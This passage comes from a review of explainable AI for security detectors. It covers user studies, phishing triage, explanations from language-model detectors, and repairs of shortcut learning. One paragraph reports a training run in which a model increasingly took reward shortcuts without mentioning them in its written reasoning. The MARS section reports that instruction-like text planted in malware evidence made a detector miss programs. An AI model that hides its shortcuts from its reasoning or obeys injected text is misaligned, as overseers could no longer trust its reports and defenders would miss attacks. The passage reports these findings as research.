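| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Reported trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed initial decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants decided fastest with written reasons, but more accurately with counterfactuals and the hybrid. The difference between those two styles was not statistically significant. Each participant saw only four alerts in each style, so each accuracy figure is based on 96 decisions.

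Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system. Trust is calibrated if people rely on a model more when it is right than when it is wrong. Measuring that requires separate results for alerts with correct recommendations and alerts with wrong ones, which the paper does not give. Accuracy does not measure calibration either, because someone who accepted every recommendation would score well if the recommendations were usually right.

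The experiment also had no condition without an explanation, so it compares explanation styles but does not show whether explanations help at all. Participants made an initial decision before reading each explanation. Comparing their accuracy before and after would have helped fill this gap, but Rajhans reports only how often they changed their minds.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2025) compared people with and without assistance. The tool suggests which groups of features, such as packet counts, to examine for each alert. It then uses SHAP to show evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer. Thirteen people with no experience of security operations classified network intrusions. When the tool made all its suggestions at once, accuracy improved by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%.

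The benefit may have come from the choice of features, the SHAP evidence or both, since participants received them together. Withholding a recommendation is still an interesting design, because people can't simply agree with the tool.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

The best evidence on this comes from a randomised experiment that Microsoft ran on its own product, an AI agent that sorts emails reported as phishing. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, gave 167 external security analysts 25 emails each and assigned them to one of three groups:

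- 52 analysts had no AI assistance and saw the emails in random order.
- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and short rationales, with the emails it considered malicious first.
- 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but did not know that an AI was involved.

The agent had classified all the original emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes. For a malicious email, this meant changing the verdict to "non-malicious" and substituting a rationale from a similar harmless email, with no details that obviously contradicted the content. Each set of 25 included one malicious email with a "non-malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict. These are the shares of emails that analysts judged correctly:

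| Email and agent's verdict | With verdicts and rationales | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, agent right | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, agent wrong | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious, agent wrong | 54% | 83% |

The agent's help made analysts much better at recognising harmless emails when its verdict was right. When it wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts using it missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. The differences in the other two rows were not statistically significant.

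Greater trust still raised average accuracy. The agent cleared 20 emails in each set, 19 of them correctly. At the rates in the table, analysts who saw its verdicts would judge about 84% of those 20 correctly, compared with 66% for analysts without AI. An evaluation that reported only these averages would not show that analysts had become much worse at catching the agent's one mistake. Deferring to the agent was also reasonable, since Bono had told the analysts that 95% of its "non-malicious" verdicts were correct.

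Bono concludes that analysts did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts. They did spend more time on malicious emails, but each analyst saw only one harmless email that the agent had flagged as malicious, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even without AI, analysts judged those emails correctly only about half the time.

The analysts saw verdicts and rationales together, so it's unclear whether the rationales made them more or less likely to miss a mistake. Finding out would require another group that saw verdicts but no rationales. The order of the emails also differed between the two groups in the table.

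Most of the gain in speed came from giving analysts fewer emails to review, not from explanations. In the product, the agent closes the emails it considers harmless, and analysts review only the rest. Bono estimated that, on a set of emails where the agent made no mistakes, analysts working this way would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without AI. The smaller number of emails accounted for about 83% of the gain, and knowing the agent's verdicts and rationales accounted for 17%.

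Bono sees the missed attacks as another reason to let the agent close emails by itself, since analysts would probably agree with it anyway. In a simulation where the agent caught 80% of malicious emails, the share found did not differ significantly from the share analysts found without AI. But if nobody reviews the cleared emails, analysts lose the chance to discover a type of attack that the agent consistently misses.

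Finding a shortcut is harder than catching one wrong verdict. A detector that relies on a shortcut may be right about nearly every alert an analyst sees, so the analyst has no reason to look for a flaw until conditions change. The experiment with planted signals in dog photographs tested whether people would reject such a model, but there seems to be no comparable experiment with security analysts.

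### Fidelity and usefulness in PROVEX

Researchers often report technical measurements and claims of usefulness together. For example, *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds explanations to KAIROS, an intrusion detector that learns what normally happens on a computer. KAIROS represents activity as a graph in which events, such as opening a file, link programs, files and network connections. It predicts each event's type from earlier activity and treats those it predicts badly as suspicious.

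PROVEX identifies the events that contributed most to an alert. Dhanuka and Rastogi tested it on a recorded attack from 2018, in which a web server program, nginx, started a command shell called bash. The shell then interacted with a file and contacted an outside address. The researchers removed one type of event at a time and ran KAIROS again:

| Event removed | Importance in the explanation | Fall in suspicion score | Alert still raised? |
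|---|---|---|---|
| Web server starts shell | 0.85 | 78% | No |
| Shell interacts with file | 0.79 | 52% | No |
| Shell contacts outside address | 0.72 | 41% | No |
| Remote login service writes to log | 0.12 | 3% | Yes |
| Task scheduler uses temporary files | 0.08 | 1% | Yes |

This intervention test is good evidence that KAIROS depended on the three highest-ranked events in this attack. As with other tests of this kind, the altered input may be unrealistic, because a shell that nobody started can't contact an outside address.

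They also report two fidelity scores, which here measure the effect of removing events rather than agreement with a surrogate model. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's output falls when the highlighted events are removed, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only those events are kept. If the original output is 0.90, a comprehensiveness of 0.82 means that the output falls to 0.08 when the highlighted events are removed. A sufficiency of 0.15 means that it falls to 0.75 when only those events are kept.

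PROVEX achieved these two values, but the second, a sufficiency of 0.15, is hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the paper, Dhanuka and Rastogi describe high sufficiency as desirable and give an example of 0.81. By that definition, 0.15 would be a poor result. They also did not compare the highlighted events with randomly chosen ones or measure stability.

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) gives a useful way to describe such results. A feature is associated with incidents if it is more active when they occur, and the model depends on it if changing it changes the output. The explanation is supported only if that dependence is specific to the behaviour in question and holds up against suitable comparisons. By this standard, the removal test shows dependence in one case, but the explanation is only partly supported because there was no random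 comparison.

The evidence that PROVEX is useful is much weaker. It consists of feedback from colleagues and the researchers' own comparison of alerts with and without explanations. The researchers acknowledge that they ran no formal user study and can't say whether analysts would investigate faster or more accurately with the explanations. Ratings from analysts would not settle that either, because they measure opinion and not the quality of decisions. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), for example, security experts gave a language model's explanations of detection rules average usefulness ratings of 3.00 to 3.10 out of 5.

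When the detector is wrong, a high-fidelity explanation may also not lead an analyst to a good judgement. After the attack, KAIROS flagged some harmless but rare events, including unusual activity by a maintenance program. PROVEX correctly identified the events that had caused the false alarm. Dhanuka and Rastogi suggest that an analyst might recognise the mistake from this explanation, but warn that the explanation could also seem to justify the alert. They did not test which would happen.

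## Written explanations from language-model detectors

A language model can act as a detector without training on labelled attacks. It reads a text description of a file or alert, writes a verdict, and can add a reason in ordinary language. For example, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to judge an alert, state its confidence from 0 to 1, and write a summary citing specific evidence. An analyst can read such a summary without knowing about SHAP or surrogate trees, but it is a much less reliable guide to how the model reached its verdict than it appears to be.

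### Why the reason is a separate output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates each token from all the text so far, and those calculations do not appear in what it writes. When a prompt asks for a reason, the model generates the reason the same way. A reason written after the verdict can't have influenced that verdict. If the reason comes first, the verdict may depend on it, but may also depend on something in the alert that the reason leaves out.

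Choi (2026), in *MARS*, cites earlier experiments in which written explanations omitted factors that had influenced the answer. In other experiments, researchers altered a model's reasoning text and found that the effect on the answer varied between tasks and models. In Choi's own study of malware detection, the main runs kept only the labels and confidence figures, so Choi later gave three of the models the same prompts and evidence again to obtain justifications. Those justifications explain new answers, which may not match the recorded verdicts.

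A model's explanation can't be based on evidence the model never received. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model that screened alerts received at most 25 events per alert, even when there were more. The model often dismissed real attacks. If the decisive event is missing from the input, a model can write a sensible explanation for the wrong verdict.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high training score without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's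 Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of them in the solutions increased by 26%. The run was small and separate from any production model, and it did not test security detection.

### Scoring claims with a fixed rule

MARS separates the interpretation of evidence from the verdict. The language model writes a list of claims about a program, and a fixed rule outside the model computes a score from them. Each claim has a statement, one of 11 categories, a severity from 1 to 5 and a confidence figure. The rule uses only the category and severity:

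score = Σ (category weight × severity multiplier)

The multipliers for the five severity levels are 0.55, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. Here is an invented example with the weights from MARS:

| Claim | Category and weight | Severity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports functions for altering another program's memory | Suspicious API usage, 2.2 | 4 | 2.75 |
| Has sections typical of packed files | Obfuscation or packing, 1.2 | 3 | 1.20 |
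| Has a trusted signature | Benign indicator, −1.5 | 3 | −1.50 |

The total is 2.45. The rule labels a program benign below a threshold, malicious at twice the threshold or above, and suspicious in between. Choi set a threshold for each language model using 197 separate programs. This program is suspicious under the threshold for Gemma4-31B (2.1) but benign under the one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2.575).

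The main test used 597 Windows and 598 Linux programs, about half of them malicious. Software collected evidence from each file without running it, including its structure, imported functions, strings and signature. Choi gave the same evidence to six language models in two ways, asking either for claims or directly for a label. The table shows accuracy on programs for which both approaches gave a usable result, with "suspicious" and "malicious" both counted as alerts:

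| Language model | Direct label | Scored claims | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 73.1% | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.8% | 86.1% | 3.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.8% | 85.3% | 11.5 |
| Gemma4-31B | 90.9% | 85.2% | 5.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7% | 71.5% | 15.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.7% | 90.6% | 9.0 |

Direct labels were more accurate than scored claims for all six models, even when Choi chose the thresholds that worked best on the test programs. The result may not hold for other categories and weights, or for every model. With another model, Gemma3-27B, which its provider later withdrew, scored claims were 16.3 points more accurate because direct labels produced many false alarms.

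High accuracy on these programs is also weak evidence that a model analysed their behaviour. Choi trained a simple classifier on five properties: processor type, file size, randomness of the bytes, packing and signature. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on benign and malicious programs) was 93.6% for Windows and 88.8% for Linux. The language models' direct labels averaged 92.4% and 90.9%. One reason for the simple classifier's accuracy is an artefact of the collection, in which 88.3% of the 32-bit Windows programs were malicious but only 14.3% of the 64-bit ones. The language models were not trained on this collection, so they could not have learned that pattern from it, but they could still have relied on signatures or familiar product names.

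### Replay, truth and the model's reasons

The score can be recomputed from the stored claims. Choi recomputed the labels from 9,456 stored records and got the original label every time, including for 2,366 records from two withdrawn models. An organisation can also change the rule and rescore old programs without running a language model. The choice of rule strongly affects the labels. The rule in the deployed version of MARS gave the same label as the tested rule in only 49.5% of cases.

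However, replaying the score repeats only the arithmetic. Choi also ran the whole process ten times on 30 Windows programs with three of the models. With scored claims, the decision whether to raise an alert was the same in all ten runs for 63–67% of programs, compared with 70–90% for direct labels. The scored decisions varied because the models wrote different claims across runs, even though the rule stayed the same.

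A replayable score also does not show that the claims are true, and no expert checked them. If the program in the invented example did not import those functions, its score would still be 2.45, because the rule never checks the statement against the file. An optional second step asks the language model to mark each claim as supported, hypothetical or unsupported. This step uses the same evidence and the same family of model, so it may repeat the original mistakes, and the tested rule does not use the marks.

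Even true claims may not reveal why the model made them. Suppose a model recognises the name of a malware family in a string and then lists several suspicious imports that the program does contain. Every claim is correct and its contribution to the score is exact, but the explanation never mentions the string that prompted the list. Choi states that MARS does not reveal the model's internal reasoning.

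Changing the evidence partly shows what the alerts depend on. When Choi removed certain indicators from the evidence for 182 programs, the share of malware that raised an alert fell by 29.2 percentage points with scored claims and by 10.0 with direct labels. This test counted alerts, so it does not show whether each claim depended on the evidence it described. In another test, Choi inserted text resembling instructions into the evidence for malicious programs. Detection with scored claims then missed 28 of the 44 programs it had previously flagged using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none of the 64 it had flagged using GLM-5.2. Malware authors control the strings in their programs, so they may be able to influence the claims too.

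### Checking reasons against code, files and logs

The most direct tests of whether written reasons are true come from vulnerability detection, where researchers can compare a model's reason with the known flaw. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models 114 pieces of vulnerable code and their repaired versions. They used two prompts and collected 4,560 responses, each with a verdict and a root cause. Another model, GPT-5, compared these causes with human-verified ones and was about 95% accurate in a sample of 400 comparisons.

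Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong reason. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a function as vulnerable but identified the wrong line as the cause and described the faulty one as "good practice". A developer who followed this explanation would probably leave the flaw in place. Some of the correct verdicts were probably lucky guesses, since half the code samples were vulnerable and only 52.5% of all verdicts were correct.

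A reason can be false about the code and still be faithful, meaning that it correctly reports why the model reached its verdict. Claude may really have flagged the function because of the line it cited, even though it was wrong about that line. Comparing the reasons with the code tests whether they are true, but provides little evidence of what produced the verdict.

Lu and colleagues also rewrote 100 small programs without changing the programs' behavior, for example by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. With the basic prompt, the average F1 score for correct reasoning fell from about 53 to 27. The flaws were the same, so even correct reasoning apparently depended partly on how the code looked.

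Newer models have similar problems. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026), two security experts examined explanations from four models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The code came from 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Every vulnerability was a use-after-free flaw, in which a program uses memory it has already released. The models' verdicts were 46–60% accurate, but the models identified the right type of flaw in only 3–16% of the vulnerable functions. Depending on the model, 19–34% of the responses relied on claims the experts could not verify from the code provided.

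Hu and colleagues developed VERA to make such claims easier to check. The language model must fill in a record of where the code reserves, releases and uses memory, and along which path through the program. VERA then runs eight checks, five of them with ordinary software and no language model. It can detect, for example, that the record lists a release of memory where the code has none.

In one example from Hu and colleagues, a misleading code comment suggested that a function call removed an entry from memory, though the call only removed it from an index. The model relied on the comment and reported a use-after-free on the next line. Its verdict was correct only because the code had a real use-after-free further down. A second language model, asked to review the explanation, also missed the mistake. Across their tests, the researchers found flawed reasoning about as often behind correct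 verdicts as behind incorrect ones.

Comparable evidence for malware and alerts is scarce, and none of the three papers described here appears to give an error rate like the 30.3% for vulnerability reports. *LCC-LLM* (2026) lists unsupported indicators among the weaknesses of existing language-model systems for malware analysis. It reports an average semantic similarity of 0.634 across 43 types of task, but a text can be similar in meaning to a good answer and still cite a web address that is not in the file. *Malaika* (2026) links reported behaviour to evidence in the program, and its reports were better than those of earlier language-model systems. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis* (2026) warns that adding outside documents to the model's input, a common way to improve its answers, could make malware explanations misleading.

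Software can easily check whether an address or time cited in an explanation appears in the log. An expert would usually have to decide whether the event was suspicious, or whether the explanation left out a harmless cause.

### Checking claims by running the model

Claims about a model require a different test from claims about a file. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) present FAX, in which a language model explains the decisions of a second model, the target. It works as follows:

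1. The language model uses tools such as SHAP to draft an explanation.
2. It splits the draft into claims that a test could contradict.
3. For uncertain claims, it changes the target's input and runs the target again.
4. It removes or rewrites refuted claims, and omits inconclusive ones or marks them as uncertain.

Step 3 is an intervention test of a written claim.

Kim and colleagues tested FAX on three models that play Crafter, a survival game, each trained to pursue different goals. The benchmark has 41 scenarios with questions such as why a model made a pickaxe instead of a sword. For each explanation, a language model predicted what the target would do in five altered situations, and the researchers ran the target to find out. Faithfulness is the share of correct predictions:

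| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of tests | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX's draft, without verification | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Asking the language model to reconsider its draft made almost no difference, while testing the claims more than doubled the score. All the written explanations were nearly perfectly fluent, so readers could not have used fluency to identify the faithful ones. The 0.46 is not the share of true statements in an explanation. The predictions differed between explanations, so an explanation that made a few simple claims may have faced an easier test. No people took part, and none of the targets was a security detector.

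On three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, FAX scored 0.70 and a language model without tools scored 0.74. Random explanations would score about 0.5. General knowledge was apparently enough to guess how these classifiers behaved. Kim and colleagues then removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it. FAX scored 0.71, while the language model without tools fell to 0.68 according to the paper's text, or 0.60 according to its table. A language model could similarly use general knowledge of malware to convincingly explain a malware detector, but miss a shortcut specific to that detector.

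The same approach could test the reasons a language-model detector gives. An investigator could delete an event that a reason cites and rerun the detector several times, because its answers vary. If two events were interchangeable, FAX's rule would still reject a true claim about one of them unless the test removed both.

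## Whether models become more reliable after an explanation-led repair

Even if researchers confirm that a detector uses a shortcut, the repair can fail, for example because the retrained model finds another one. A repair can also work despite a wrong diagnosis, because new training data may help for unrelated reasons. To show that explanations make detectors more reliable, researchers therefore have to compare the repaired model on new data with both the original and a model repaired without explanations.

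### Repairs and the faults they address

The simplest repair is to remove a feature and retrain. This can work if only one field, such as a host address, carries the information behind the shortcut. In nPrintML, so many other features carried the same information that removing the leading ones barely changed the score.

Removing features can also make a detector worse at one task while its average score improves. When Roy and Minu kept only the behavioural features, the macro-F1 of one tree-based model rose by about 4 points, although scores varied widely between the three random splits. The same model had detected 27.78% of DNS beaconing before the change, but afterwards it detected none. They attribute the earlier detections to the model having memorised the attacker's address, but they had also removed ports and protocol fields, which may have held genuine evidence.

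Rebalancing or recollecting the data so that a shortcut no longer predicts the label is better suited to shortcuts that affect many features, such as the connections left open in the Heartbleed recordings. New data can contain new artefacts, though. When Mohammed and Zhang varied the share of packed programs, the leading artefact changed.

If developers can't collect more data, they can penalise the model during training for relying on the suspect evidence. Some penalties apply to the model's attributions. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) warn in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that penalising attributions doesn't guarantee a correction, because a model's attributions can change while its outputs stay the same.

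Rejecting the model is the right response when its input lacks the necessary evidence, as when a function is vulnerable only because of code elsewhere. A milder option is to withhold individual predictions. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes two systems, Transcend and Transcendent, that withhold low-confidence predictions when malware has changed since training. Withholding them gives little protection against a shortcut that makes the detector confident.

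### Five biases in a detector of generated domain names

Malware often needs to contact a server for instructions. Defenders could block a fixed address, so some malware uses a domain generation algorithm to produce thousands of domain names and looks them up one by one. The attacker needs to register only one of them, so most of the lookups fail, and a detector can search the failed names for signs of such an algorithm.

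In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) reproduced the leading detector, a neural network that receives only the characters of a domain name. The malicious names came from 106 algorithms, and the benign ones came from a month of failed lookups on a university network. The detector was 99.86% accurate in the usual test.

Drichel and Meyer compared 20 white-box explanation methods and chose five. They calculated attributions for every character, grouped similar attributions automatically and read through the groups. This led them to five biases, which they investigated further:

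- **Length:** No malicious name in the training data had more than 59 characters. When they modified one algorithm to produce names of every possible length, the network classified many of the long ones as benign.
- **Dots:** Benign names contained 7.12 dots on average, and malicious names 1.08. In the length experiment, the share classified as benign jumped whenever a longer name needed another dot.
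- **The prefix "www.":** They added it to 585,907 malicious names that the network had detected, and the network then missed 74% of them.
- **The ending:** They retrained the network without any names from the Mirai malware. It then detected Mirai names ending in "online" or "tech" but classified all those ending in "support" as benign.
- **Validity and origin:** Of the benign names, 7.64% were not valid domain names, whereas all the malicious ones were. Some groups of benign names also contained the university's own domain.

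The prefix experiment is the clearest intervention test, and an attacker could make the same change with almost no effort. The evidence on validity is weaker because it describes the data without showing how much the network relied on the difference.

### The corrected detector

Drichel and Meyer trained a network on only the registered part of each domain name, such as "example" in www.example.com, because the owner can freely choose what comes before it and could have registered it under another ending. They also discarded invalid names and kept only one name for each registered part, so that the university's domain could not appear in both the training and test data. These changes reduced but did not remove the difference in length between benign and malicious names.

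| Names used for training and testing | Accuracy | Malicious names detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection, full names | 99.86% | 99.98% | 0.26% |
| Valid and varied, full names | 96.92% | 98.07% | 4.24% |
| Valid and varied, no endings | 95.42% | 97.95% | 7.13% |
| Valid and varied, registered part and ending | 93.08% | 93.70% | 7.56% |
| Valid and varied, registered part only | 89.14% | 88.82% | 10.54% |

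Accuracy first dropped before the researchers had removed any part of the names. They had changed only the selection of names, which altered the training data and also made the test harder. Accuracy fell further when they removed the other parts, and the final network missed every name from two of the algorithms.

### When a lower score is more accurate

Suppose a detector finds 80% of attacks by their behaviour and the other 20% only by the address of a particular machine. It scores 100% in a test that includes this machine. After a developer removes the address feature and retrains the detector, the score falls to 80%. On a network where attacks come from other machines, the original would also find only 80%, so the lower score is a better estimate of how either version would perform there. But if the removed feature had been genuine evidence of an attack, the same drop would mean the detector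 had become worse. Only a test on suitable new data can distinguish these cases.

Drichel and Meyer trained the corrected detector on domain names available by November 2017 and tested it on lookups from the company Siemens in April 2019. The test included about 311 million benign names and 1.2 million malicious ones from 46 algorithms. Averaged over the algorithms, the detector found 85.7% of malicious names and raised false alarms on 0.51% of benign ones. It found every name from three of the four algorithms that were new since training, but only 14.84% of the names from the fourth.

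The laboratory detection rate of 88.8% was a reasonable guide to this result, but the laboratory false-alarm rate of 10.5% was about 20 times the actual rate of 0.51%. A lower laboratory score is therefore not necessarily a better estimate. Even 0.51% of 311 million is about 1.6 million false alarms, more than the number of malicious names. Drichel and Meyer point out that nobody should act on a single name, since an infected computer usually looks up many.

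Random guessing was the only baseline for the repaired detector on the company data. Without the original detector's score, the test shows how well the repaired detector worked there but not whether the repair helped. The repair does defeat the "www." trick, because the new network never receives the prefix.

Drichel and Meyer propose running the corrected network alongside one that reads full names. If only the corrected network flags a name, an attacker may be exploiting a bias. If only the full-name network flags it, the name may come from an algorithm that the corrected network misses. Treating either result as an alarm would also combine the false alarms of both networks.

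### Grouping explanations to find repeated artefacts

Researchers had already used grouped attributions to find shortcuts in image classifiers. Anders and colleagues extended an earlier method called SpRAy to ImageNet, a collection with more than a million photographs. It works on one class of images at a time:

1. Calculate an attribution for every image with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Measure how similar the attributions are and link each one to its nearest neighbours.
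3. Divide the linked attributions into groups.
4. Calculate how clearly the groups are separated, and rank the classes by this score.
5. Look at the images in the most distinct groups and decide whether they share an artefact.

The attributions highlighted a watermark shared by one group of garbage-truck photographs. But a distinct group does not always indicate a shortcut. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct groups were valid examples, while the third consisted of bare male torsos.

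Anders and colleagues also tested the method on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they coloured 20% of that digit's examples and trained a separate model. The grouping revealed most of the models that used the colour. It missed the model for the digit 8, even though colouring all the test images often caused that model to classify them as 8.

They then tried two ways of reducing a model's dependence on an artefact. The first, A-ClArC, adds the artefact to images of other classes and continues training, so that it no longer indicates one class. The second, P-ClArC, changes the numbers that the network calculates internally. A linear classifier learns which direction v in those numbers separates images with the artefact from images without it. P-ClArC then replaces the internal numbers a with

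a − v(v · a) + v(v · z)

where v has length 1 and z is the average for clean images. If the internal numbers are (3, 5), the second represents the artefact, and its clean average is 1, the result is (3, 1). This needs no retraining, but it also deletes any useful information in the same direction.

When every test digit was coloured, some of the original models fell to about 10% accuracy, while those repaired with A-ClArC stayed close to their normal 99%. On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues compared A-ClArC with the same amount of extra training on unchanged images. When they added the artefact to every test image, the repaired models did much better for a jigsaw pattern and for Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons. They improved little for the garbage-truck watermark, which had barely affected the original model.

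### A later comparison with other repairs

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared newer repairs on nine versions of five image datasets. Most versions had 800 training images, with only eight of a given class going against the shortcut. One model was trained to recognise cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, whose images differed in colour. Its accuracy was 99.0% on validation data with the same imbalance, but 55.3% when every combination of hospital and diagnosis counted equally.

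The comparison included three explanation-based repairs: P-ClArC, CFKD, and a method related to P-ClArC that penalises sensitivity to the artefact. CFKD generates altered images that change the model's output. An expert checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. The other two repairs did not use explanations. One retrained the last layer on balanced data, and the other gave more weight to groups with many errors.

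An explanation-based repair did best on eight of the nine versions, and CFKD did best on six. This is encouraging, but the comparison favoured CFKD in some ways. A model trained on balanced data served as the expert, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. Last-layer retraining was usually done with only 32 images. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so the comparison is not fully independent.

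In this comparison, the other repair methods had the correct artefact label for every image. In practice, someone has to supply those labels, and SpRAy did this poorly when the artefact was complex or few images broke its usual link to a class. Some useful groups appeared only after extensive adjustment, and Delzer and Bender doubt that a person who did not already know the artefact could reproduce them.

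### Recollecting network traffic

Unlike people working with old photographs, security researchers can often stage new attacks. Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues used explanations to decide what traffic to collect next (*In Search of netUnicorn*, 2023). They trained four models on traffic from a campus network to detect password guessing against a web service, then tested them on traffic between machines at three cloud providers.

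The first models had perfect F1 scores on the campus data but only 0.56–0.66 on the cloud data. Trustee's surrogate trees split first on the time to live, which was the same for nearly all the machines that produced benign traffic because of how the campus network was arranged. LIME and SHAP also ranked this feature first for all 100 flows examined.

The team collected new data from a more varied set of machines. The next trees relied on another shortcut, the amount of data that the server initially said it could receive. For the third dataset, the researchers made the attack tool open a separate connection for each password and collected more benign traffic of more kinds. These are the F1 scores on the cloud data:

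| Training data | Simple neural network | Gradient boosting | Random forest | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| First recollection | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Second recollection | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| More data without explanations, second round | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| First recollection, second shortcut feature removed | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

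F1 scores on the campus data fell from 1.0 to 0.88–0.97 over the same two rounds, while the models improved on the new network. For the two neural networks, removing the second shortcut feature worked almost as well as re-collecting the data, but this was not true of the two tree-based models.

The evidence for this explanation-led repair is unusually good because it includes comparisons with the original models and with a repair made without explanations. But the last round of data collection changed the attack and added more varied benign traffic, and someone might have made the same improvements without looking at a tree. A fairer comparison would have added equally varied traffic without using explanations.

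The repaired models' average F1 score fell to about 0.85 when Beltiukov and colleagues switched to a different password-guessing tool, although the trees no longer showed an obvious shortcut. After retraining on attacks from both tools, the scores were 0.91–0.96.

### Recent tests on new networks and later malware

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, tested a common repair on industrial networks. Exact port numbers can reveal which dataset a record came from, so the researchers replaced the numbers with four broad groups, such as "well-known" and "none". Four small models then had F1 scores of about 0.97 on the dataset they were trained on. When tested on data with a realistic share of attacks, they scored 0.18–0.28 on a second network and 0.09–0.13 on a third. Labelling every record an attack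 would score about 0.19 on the second network and 0.14 on the third.

SHAP showed that the models now relied on the port groups. The decision tree's most important feature was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack traffic in the training dataset but in less than 0.5% on the other two networks. Part of the drop on the third network may have occurred because its data had no TCP flags and the researchers filled those fields with zeros.

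Hakim and colleagues report scores on the new networks only for models with grouped ports. These repaired models failed there, but the results don't show whether they were better or worse than models with exact ports. The researchers also tried adding labelled traffic from the second network, a repair that needed no explanations. Adding about 14,800 records raised the decision tree's F1 score on that network from 0.17 to 0.64, but one of the neural networks did not improve with any amount they tried.

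For malware detectors, an explanation-led repair should be compared with regular retraining. According to *Trident* (2026), the main response to changing malware is to have experts label new samples and retrain the detector, which is effective but expensive. Explanations could be worthwhile if they reduced the number of samples experts must label. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) cites doubts raised in an analysis about whether complex explanations of changes in malware improve enough on simpler methods.

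No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested all three versions of a security detector (the original, one repaired with explanations and one repaired without) on later malware or a new network. The best evidence that explanation-led repair works in security is still the 2023 password-guessing experiment.

### A sound test of a repair

A convincing test would have five steps:

1. **Name the suspected shortcut.** The investigator states which evidence the detector uses and predicts what will happen if it changes, for example that adding "www." will make malicious names look benign.
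2. **Intervene on it.** The investigator makes a realistic change to the evidence, together with any other features that carry the same information, and runs the original detector again.
3. **Retrain.** Besides the repaired model, the developer trains one on the original data and one with a repair chosen without explanations. The two repairs should use similar amounts of new data and expert time.
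4. **Search for substitutes.** The investigator explains the repaired model and repeats the first three steps if another shortcut appears.
5. **Test every version on independently collected data.** The data should come from another network, a later period or new malware families, and nobody should use it to choose the repairs.

The last condition is easy to break. Beltiukov and colleagues cited the poor scores on the cloud data as one reason for treating the second feature as a shortcut. Because those scores influenced the repair, data from another network would have provided a cleaner final test.

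*DRMD* (2025) lists three requirements for testing malware detectors fairly over time. All training files must be older than the test files, the test files must come from the same period, and the share of malware must be realistic. To summarise several periods, researchers can average the scores of each neighbouring pair, then average those results. For example, F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months give pair averages of 0.8 and 0.6, and an overall score of 0.7. Researchers should also report the monthly scores, because a detector that scored a steady 0.7 would get the same overall score.

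Results for each type of attack are also necessary, because an average can hide a complete failure such as the one on DNS beaconing. Drichel and Meyer already had the company data, so they could have filled the largest gap in the domain-name study fairly easily by training the original design on the same names from 2017 and testing both versions.

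## Explanations in digital forensics and in court

A security team that handles thousands of alerts can tolerate some false ones. A forensic finding concerns one particular item, such as a voice recording that a defendant calls fake, and a judge or jury may rely on it. The other side can dispute the finding, and the tool's good average performance is a weak defence if it does badly on similar recordings. A court therefore needs to know the tool's error rate under the relevant conditions. A test on studio recordings may be a poor guide to how well the tool handles a compressed voice message from a phone.

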